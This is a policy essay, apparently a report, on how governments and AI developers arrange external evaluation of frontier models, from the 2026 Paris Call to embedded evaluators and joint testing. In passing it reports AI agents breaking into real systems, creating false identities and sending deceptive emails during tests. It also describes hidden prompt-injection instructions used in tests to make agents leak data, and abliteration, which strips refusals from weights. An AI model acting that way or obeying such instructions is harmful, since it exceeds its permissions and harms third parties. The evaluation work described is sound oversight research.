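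Britain signed the Paris Call without the United States, after two summits at which the two countries had made the same choice. The wording may be one reason. Britain had complained that the 2025 Paris statement avoided hard questions about security, and the Paris Call deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But Britain also had a different prime minister by then, and the change of government may explain the signature as much as the change of wording.

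The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting. The United States was therefore the only listed participant that did not sign. The accounts of the meeting give no reason, but Bessent's presence suggests that Washington wanted to hear the discussion without being bound by its result. Germany, Italy and China are not listed as participants, so their absence from the Dutch list is not evidence that they refused to sign. France had sought a joint statement from all seven G7 members, but only four signed the text.

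Google and Meta did not sign either, as BetaKit pointed out, and xAI and the leading Chinese developers are missing from both official lists. Macron nonetheless announced commitments "from everyone" on three priorities, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). That overstates the result, because Bessent attended the meeting and his government made no commitments.

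### What the signatories promised

The Paris signatories made three groups of commitments. They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As part of this, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

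They also committed themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment goes further on external review than anything in the earlier summit texts. What it requires varies by country, and it requires very little of a company whose national authority has set no standards or only voluntary ones.

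A later passage, which covers only developers, is more guarded. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders no access to its unreleased models could argue that this is its existing practice. ABC Color's summary, that developers will make it easier for independent experts to evaluate their systems, leaves out these conditions, so readers of the press coverage could easily believe that the companies had agreed to give outsiders access without conditions.

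Developers make a firmer promise about shutdowns. They will put in place mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, a stage that ministers in Seoul had left out of part of their text. "Within their control" excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models. For these models, developers only acknowledge the risk from people who strip out the safeguards. The declaration mentions "abliteration", a technique that finds the internal signal associated with refusing a request and removes it from the weights.

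The third group of commitments is about sharing information and early warnings. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also recognise the value of aligning how they classify and report serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In October France had asked the G7 for a high-level group. In November it settled for this similar but much weaker wording, even though the government that had objected to a new body was not signing. France may have kept the wording soft in the hope that Washington would join later, or the companies and other governments may have had their own doubts. Either way, the signatories made a concession to the American position without getting an American signature. A host that has already lost the resisting party should review its draft and ask which concessions it still needs.

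The official versions also differ slightly. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". Canada's version leaves out "verification". Canada posted its page about an hour before the French presidency did, so the organisers may have added the word at the last minute. The difference has little legal effect, because the sentence describes what the participants discussed and commits nobody. But two signatories that publish different texts will have a problem if they later disagree about whether they promised to check each other's work. Hosts should circulate one final copy and ask every participant to publish it.

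The sharpest criticism has been about enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, argued that the declaration lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents. But he said such a text "will never work" without regulators to follow up, because earlier voluntary commitments had not worked.

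He is right that nobody has the job. The signatories of the Paris Call set no deadline for the common framework or the repository and name no organisation to run either. They only recognise that the institutes' network can play a role. His prediction is too strong, though, because that network grew out of a non-binding statement once the institutes took up the work. The signatories could repeat this without much expense if one institute, perhaps the British or the French, offered to host the repository and published its own results there first.

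### Two refusals in arms control

Arms-control negotiators have moved a blocked text to another forum before, with mixed results. By the summer of 1996, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, had nearly finished a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. India refused to accept it. Its government wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It also objected to a rule that the treaty would take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, had ratified it. In August India stopped the conference from adopting the text or sending it to the United Nations.

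Australia then put the same text before the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. The United States and the other four recognised nuclear powers signed it two weeks later.

The change of forum got around India's veto in Geneva, but the treaty's text let any of the 44 named states block its entry into force by not ratifying. Some of the nuclear powers had insisted on the list because they did not want to be bound while their rivals remained free to test. Thirty years later, the treaty lacks nine of the 44 ratifications. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

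The treaty has still had effects. The signatories set up a commission in Vienna that runs a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea has been the only country known to have conducted a nuclear test explosion. The main limit is that, until the treaty takes effect, the signatories can monitor a suspected country from outside but cannot demand an inspection on its territory.

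Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons failed in 2001. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no system for checking compliance, and in 1995 a group of its member states began negotiating a protocol to add one. The chair's 2001 draft would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators if another state suspected a violation. The United States rejected the draft that July and said that no amendment would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would expose commercial secrets and defence research, and that a determined cheat could still hide a weapons programme.

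The group broke up within weeks without a result and has not met since. The other governments could in principle have taken the draft elsewhere, as Australia did with the test ban, but none did. In 2022 the member states set up a new working group whose subjects include verification, so the refusal delayed their work on it by more than 20 years.

Several differences help to explain the two outcomes. The test ban was almost complete and had very wide support, while many passages of the biological draft were still in dispute. Some governments with their own doubts about the biological draft were content to let the United States take the blame. India had tested only one nuclear device by 1996, so a treaty without it still covered the countries that had carried out nearly all the tests. In 2001 the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so other countries had little reason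 to open their own laboratories under a system that left out the American ones. Seismographs can also detect a nuclear explosion from another country, while inspectors have to enter a laboratory to learn what it is making.

The American refusal in the G7 looks more like the biological case, because the resisting party has the largest industry, it worries about secrets, and evaluators cannot judge its unreleased models from a distance. But the comparison is imperfect, because foreign institutes can test released models from outside, much as seismic stations detect explosions. Also, American drug companies largely shared their government's concerns about inspection in 2001, whereas three of the largest American AI companies signed the Paris Call.

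Drafters can also learn from the test ban not to make an agreement's start depend on the government most likely to stay out. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the Geneva conference in 1997, needed ratification by any 40 states. It took effect in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. The Paris Call has no such threshold, so the nine governments can begin whenever they like.

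### Is there anything left to test?

BetaKit questioned how effective the Paris commitments could be without broader support, especially from the two countries that lead in AI. The strongest form of this objection is that a testing coalition without the American and Chinese governments could test few important models. The list of companies supports this. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada develop general-purpose language models, but Synthesia makes video avatars and Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators. If the nine governments could test only companies based in their own countries, they would miss nearly all the models that worry them.

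The usual reply is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed on their own behalf. A company can invite a foreign institute to test its models even if the company's own government has not signed, and American developers have already let British evaluators test models before release. Bessent's attendance also makes it unlikely that the companies signed without the US government's knowledge.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, the companies promised little that is new, since their support for outside evaluation has to be consistent with existing arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep working with the British institute and refuse a request from the Norwegian or Japanese government without breaking the declaration. Second, the US government can overrule them. An order like the one in June that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models would prevent a company from giving a foreign evaluator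 the access it had promised, and the Paris Call doesn't oblige companies to resist such an order.

Contrary to the objection, there is also worthwhile work other than testing unreleased American models. The nine governments can run common tests on released models, including those of Google and Meta, and agree on a format for results and on what counts as a serious incident. None of this requires Washington or Beijing to sign, and it would give both a more exact proposal to respond to than the one the White House called vague.

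So the objection applies to unreleased models but not to most others. The coalition can find out how much the companies' signatures change this. One of its institutes, preferably not the British one, could cite the Paris Call and ask OpenAI or Anthropic for two weeks with a model before its release. If the company agrees and Washington does not intervene, the coalition can test more than its critics think. If the company declines, it will have to say whether the obstacle is its own policy or its government's, and the nine governments will know which of the two to negotiate with.

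## When the resisting party is a developer

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Fourteen months later it signed a White House accord that promises an independent external auditor. A company, like a government, may refuse one text and accept another on the same subject, but negotiators have different ways of persuading each.

The main difference is that a legislature can compel a company. A developer that objects to European law must still obey it or stay out of the European market. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could handle images, saying the EU's rules were unpredictable.

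Companies also worry about rivals that do not sign. Suppose two developers plan to release similar models in the same month, and outside review takes four weeks. If only one accepts review, the other has four weeks of sales to itself. Each may therefore refuse a review that it would accept if its rival were bound too. A pledge can address this by taking effect only once, say, three of the five largest developers have joined. Requiring all five would let one holdout block the pledge, as holdouts among the 44 states whose ratification is required have blocked the test-ban treaty.

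Finally, a company's own government may forbid what the company would accept, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

### The EU's code of practice

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, which the Commission published in July 2025, but they must obey the EU AI Act either way. *AI Act*, a commentary by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, reports that companies that do not sign have to prove their compliance by other means and that the Commission announced it would check them more strictly.

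The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission describes the last as relevant only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, this chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, for example to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. In return, evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

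A company is exempt from external evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is easy to abuse, because a company could deter serious evaluators by offering little time and poor access. Regulators can guard against this by asking whom the company approached and on what terms.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Meta did not sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He objected to the code as a whole, so his statement does not show whether Meta objected to the external evaluators in particular.

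xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other requirements harmful to innovation. Because companies could sign the chapters separately, the EU obtained xAI's commitment to external evaluation despite the quarrel over copyright. Negotiators who have to combine testing with unrelated subjects could divide their text in the same way.

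### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. These powers also apply to companies that did not sign the code, so Meta gained no exemption by refusing.

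The AI Office began with formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covered security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

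By that account, the office picked the 30 companies because they had been silent, whether or not they had signed the code. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta received a request or whether the stricter checks on non-signatories have begun. Mondaq treats the AI Office's model evaluations as still to come.

The office may find it hard to use its strongest powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), although a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it. The office also faces political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. A Commission official told her that the office wanted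 a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027.

### Testing by agreement with Washington

American developers have accepted testing by their own government, though no law requires it. CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

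NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

NIST's announcement does not explain how long CAISI has access to a model, who decides what to publish, or what happens if the evaluators find something dangerous. It describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so the developer apparently still decides whether to fix a flaw and when to release the model. No law requires a developer to take part, so it can presumably also withdraw.

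Companies can benefit from these tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought attackers could not exploit the vulnerabilities, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A negotiator who wants a company's consent can offer this sort of help if the evaluators are skilled enough to give it.

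The unpublished White House framework of August 2026 is apparently more demanding. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and that their own employees' use of it would be limited during that time. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. The companies at the White House meeting, including Meta, agreed to it.

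The CAISI agreements do not give other governments a right to the findings and, as far as is known, neither does the framework. If CAISI tests a model in a classified environment, the developer may not be free to share the results either. A foreign institute should therefore ask for its own test instead of relying on the American results.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go beyond testing and let outsiders work on their premises. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting "embedded" evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

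Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an American evaluation organisation, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This discourages the company from removing a passage just because it is embarrassing. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs the company's permission to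 publish.

Anthropic chose METR, so readers may doubt how critical METR's reports will be. An earlier project is somewhat reassuring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the company's use of a small staff survey as evidence about risk.

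The size of the team is a more serious limitation. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six researchers will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the paperwork. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator that can give the bank orders, a power METR does not have over Anthropic.

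OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their terms are narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects them from the parties' own announcements:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
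- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other accounts support the main points. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff. Such interviews "help you find your blind spots," she said in Boise State Public Radio's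 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

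OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Any of this may turn out to be true, but for now Altman's promise of employee-like access remains unfulfilled. As thezvi points out, the four projects also do not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such checks are one of the main reasons to put an auditor inside a company.

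### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has no legal force. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

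The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will instead meet to develop standards. The four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, include no deadline and no promise to publish anything. A developer could therefore comply with the accord even if its auditor reported a serious failure to the board committee and no government learned of it.

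OpenAI has presented its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. The assessors cover only part of the company's controls, so OpenAI would still need a broader audit to fully meet the third promise.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who sees the findings | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, external evaluation | The developer | The developer and the AI Office | The AI Office has asked some developers for information |
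| EU AI Act, official evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | None announced |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI does the testing itself | US officials and the developer | More than 40 evaluations by May |
| Anthropic's embedded team | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the public after limited redactions | Six METR staff have access |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI, then the public after redactions, with some exceptions | Agreements signed |
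| White House accord | Each company | A committee of the company's board | OpenAI has named assessors |

The last three arrangements let a company choose its own reviewer, so other governments will reasonably treat the results as weaker evidence than a test by a public institute. Who chose the reviewer matters less when the reviewer can publish freely. A government that cannot get its own evaluators into a company could ask the company to give the evaluators it already uses the same publication terms as METR.

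### What has moved developers to accept review

Law has probably persuaded more companies to accept external review than anything else has. Six large developers signed the whole EU code and xAI signed the safety chapter when fines were still a year away. They accepted external evaluation in principle, with exceptions, and the Commission can now ask what they have done about it. Meta refused to sign despite the prospect of enforcement, but it still has to answer questions under the Act.

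The EU law depends on market access, since the Commission has little leverage over a developer that does not sell in Europe. The EU has not yet publicly restricted a frontier model on safety grounds, so nobody knows whether a company facing a restriction would open its model to evaluators or withdraw it. A smaller country is more likely than the EU to lose the product, so it would do better to set conditions jointly with its neighbours.

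Government purchasing has achieved less so far. OpenAI has proposed an American federal framework with third-party audits and a "procurement gate", a set of conditions for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that these requirements depend on steps the proposal doesn't state. For example, an agency can hardly require audited models until somebody has defined an adequate audit. The idea is still useful to states whether or not they are aligned with the United States, because a government can put conditions in its own contracts without a treaty or a new regulator. The nine governments that signed the Paris Call could start by agreeing on a common contract clause.

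A resisting developer responds fastest to a rival's pledge. Altman answered Amodei the same day, but OpenAI took two months to announce terms, and they fell well short of what he had said. When one company publicly matches another's promise, governments should immediately ask it for the details that are usually weakened later, such as the right to interview staff.

Publicity can lead a developer to grant access it hadn't given before, though sometimes only briefly. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigate on site. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI first gave them two days, then extended this to six. OpenAI later announced its assessors in the same week that California sued it over this and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By then the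 company was also under pressure from Anthropic's example, the accord and its own earlier promise, so nobody can tell which pressure mattered most.

The voluntary agreements with CAISI have led to far more known tests than European law has, but the comparison is slightly unfair. CAISI's programme began two years before the Commission had its powers. The US government is also a major customer and can cut off a company's foreign sales, so developers may volunteer more readily for it than for a government without that leverage.

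### The companies' case against external review

Developers' most common worry is leaks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds details of its architecture even from METR's embedded team because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR tries to address this concern by letting only the researchers on a particular evaluation see the model's answers and by using an animal codename for the model, such as "playful-panda", with everyone else at METR (METR, 2026). The team embedded at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These measures should prevent most accidental leaks, but they offer less protection against an evaluator who deliberately steals information.

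Developers can also fairly complain about duplicated tests. A developer that sells worldwide could face American, British and European evaluators, in addition to those it hires. A 30-day American review followed by a European test of 20 business days would delay a release by about 58 days, but running them at the same time would cut the delay to 30. Governments can reduce the burden further by accepting each other's results on routine benchmarks and spending their own time on questions that nobody else has asked. Some repetition is still useful, though. CAISI's staff misjudged the ChatGPT Agent flaws at first, and a second team can catch that kind of mistake.

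The third complaint, that reviewers may be incompetent, has become harder to dismiss. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a test because Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, had misconfigured the environment. Government evaluators have had trouble too. Nolan reported that during AISI's cyber tests in July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

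Developers also make such mistakes, though, and the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing. Poor containment is therefore a reason to set security standards for everyone who tests dangerous models, inside or outside the company. Anthropic took roughly this view. It paused external cyber testing after its models broke into real systems, then resumed it with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

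Developers should not be the only judges of which evaluators are qualified, because they could reject any that were likely to cause them trouble. Governments could instead publish a list of evaluators that meet agreed standards of skill, security and financial independence. The developer would choose from the list and could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. If it rejected every evaluator on the list, the government would have good reason to conclude that competence was not the real objection.

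## Designing a test that a resisting party will accept

A party that accepts inspection has to reveal enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that the other side can exploit the information. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit weapons because few inspections meet both requirements. In their mathematical model, if inspections revealed only violations, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They could make inspections strict enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

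A party may resist inspection even if it has nothing to hide. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the late 1990s, although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had concealed the programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. A negotiator could make the same mistake about a government that keeps foreign evaluators away from its developers' models.

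### Working out how much access is enough

Suppose a government has promised to tell its partners whenever one of its developers' models fails an agreed test. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, hiding a failure gains the government 10, because the model can go on sale at once, but loses it 25 if the partners find out. If the chance of detection is p, hiding a failure gains it 10 − 25p on average, so it no longer benefits from cheating once p reaches 40%. The agreement itself is worth 6 to the government, minus whatever it loses from what the tests expose.

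| Access for foreign evaluators | Chance of detection | Average gain from cheating | Cost of exposure | Net value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | 30% | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Supervised testing on the developer's premises | 50% | −2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Full access | 90% | −12.5 | 8 | −2 |

The government would sign an agreement that allowed only interface access, but it would then cheat. Full access would deter cheating, but the government would refuse to sign. Only supervised testing both deters cheating and leaves the government better off than it would be without an agreement.

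Negotiators can also change the penalty. If the penalty for being caught were 40, a 25% chance of detection would deter cheating, and the partners could make do with the public interface. If it were only 8, even certain detection would not be enough. This is a problem for voluntary agreements, where the main penalty is embarrassment, because better tests will not stop a government that is willing to be embarrassed.

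*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two properties that make a technology hard to inspect, and AI has both. The first is that military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation. The second is that the technology is tied into the rest of the economy or the armed forces, so a close look exposes more information. A model that repairs software can also attack it, and the computers that hold an unreleased model also hold a company's most valuable secrets. When it comes to verification, AI models are more like aircraft than large warships. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes.

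Negotiators can sometimes redesign an inspection to make it acceptable. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept such inspections of its own sites. It later proposed intrusive inspection of only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the chance of detection high enough. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

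### Testing without handing over a model

In the design that reveals the least, each state's institute tests the models of that state's developers, using methods that all the parties have agreed on. No foreigner sees an unreleased model. The results are comparable if the institutes follow the methods, but the other parties cannot tell whether an institute tried hard to find problems or reported everything it found.

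This is also the most mature design, since the institutes' network already has common guidance (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance builds on a NIST draft that covers only automated benchmarks, not how two institutes should compare their red-teaming or their studies of how much a model helps a novice. According to AISI, the network's members had also not settled how flexible a common report template should be. Negotiators would need such a template because two reports that leave out different things are hard to compare.

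Institutes can go further by testing the same publicly available model together. This shows whether they reach the same answer and exposes little beyond their own methods. It reveals nothing about unreleased models. The network has published three such exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model | General knowledge, keeping to a supplied text, and use of several languages |
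| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Two open-weight models | Following safety rules in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine; Singapore led on fraud and data leaks, the UK on cyber security | One closed and one open-weight model for fraud and leaks, two open-weight models for cyber security | Fraud and leaks in nine languages; two sets of hacking puzzles |

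The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first joint testing exercise as a "proof-of-concept". The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the participants in the second. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the network released the results of the third at a meeting in Vancouver. The full report on the third, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has the most information about how testers differ.

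### How far the testers disagreed

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In the part on fraud and data leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. People from the institutes read what the agent did and marked it pass or fail. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%.

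Annotators did not always agree on what counted as safe. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without making them anonymous. Some forced a pass or fail onto unclear cases, while others more readily marked them "not applicable". The Canadian institute's chapter gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57%, while the French institute's chapter gives it as 60%, a difference of about five tasks. If a treaty required a pass rate of 58%, the choice of figure would determine whether the model passed.

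Two other AI models also marked the results, since human marking is slow. One model's marks differed from the human annotators' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models usually marked more leniently than people, but more strictly in Mandarin Chinese. If an agreement doesn't specify which model does the marking, each party can therefore affect its own score by choosing one.

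A good score can also mislead. The smaller model seemed eight percentage points better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that it was simply worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

In the cyber part, the British, EU and Australian testers ran two models under a common baseline and then changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference overall, but the choice of puzzles mattered a great deal. One model solved about 67% of the puzzles in a set called Intercode and about 10% in a harder set called Cybench.

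Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's. The detailed analysis and the summary give different answers about which model was affected, so an institute following the summary's advice might adjust the wrong one. The testers also found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of the other's. Four of ten attempts at one puzzle failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist.

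Joint testing is still useful despite these problems. The institutes said their main purpose was to study methods, and they found the errors because several teams examined the same runs. But the exercise used few tasks, and the fraud and leakage results come from a single run in each language. Two institutes could each run the same test, without seeing the other's results, and publish the difference between their scores. Without that figure, a government cannot tell whether another country's surprising result comes from the model or from the tester.

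### The network's new name and the American role

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said in its mission statement that it was meant to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government, which became the network's coordinator, said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and it connected the work to public trust and AI adoption.

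The name change mostly affects what members do with a result. A safety group would be expected to say which results are dangerous, while a measurement group can publish a score and let each government judge it. That probably makes membership easier for an administration that dislikes talk of catastrophic risk. Giving up the old name was a small concession, because the same ten members stayed in and still work on evaluation.

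US participation in the network has been uneven. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* says that CAISI founded it in November 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The United States helped lead the first joint exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two. The second came out three weeks after President Trump took office, so the US absence may have had more to do with the change of government than with any objection.

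Even so, the third exercise used CAISI's code to run the Cybench puzzles, and the network's guidance is based on the NIST draft. The United States has kept supplying test methods while other countries did the joint testing. A negotiator could ask CAISI to run the next exercise's tasks on an open-weight model in the United States and send in its scores. The Americans would not have to admit outside testers or reveal anything about an unreleased model.

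### Supervised testing on the developer's premises

None of these arrangements lets foreign evaluators examine an unreleased model. The design that allows this with a moderate burden is to bring the evaluators to the developer. They arrive with their own tasks and run them on the company's computers while its staff watch. The transcripts stay in the building, and the evaluators leave with a report in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

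This gives good evidence of how a particular model behaved on a particular day. It does not prove that the company will sell the same version, or that it has no more capable model elsewhere. The company can easily narrow the first gap by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, which a later inspector can check against the model in use. Ruling out a more capable model is much harder, because somebody would have to examine the company's other computers.

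Companies have hosted private evaluators on their premises since 2026, but apparently not yet foreign government institutes. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists what embedded evaluators need to be credible: full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find. Companies should also admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

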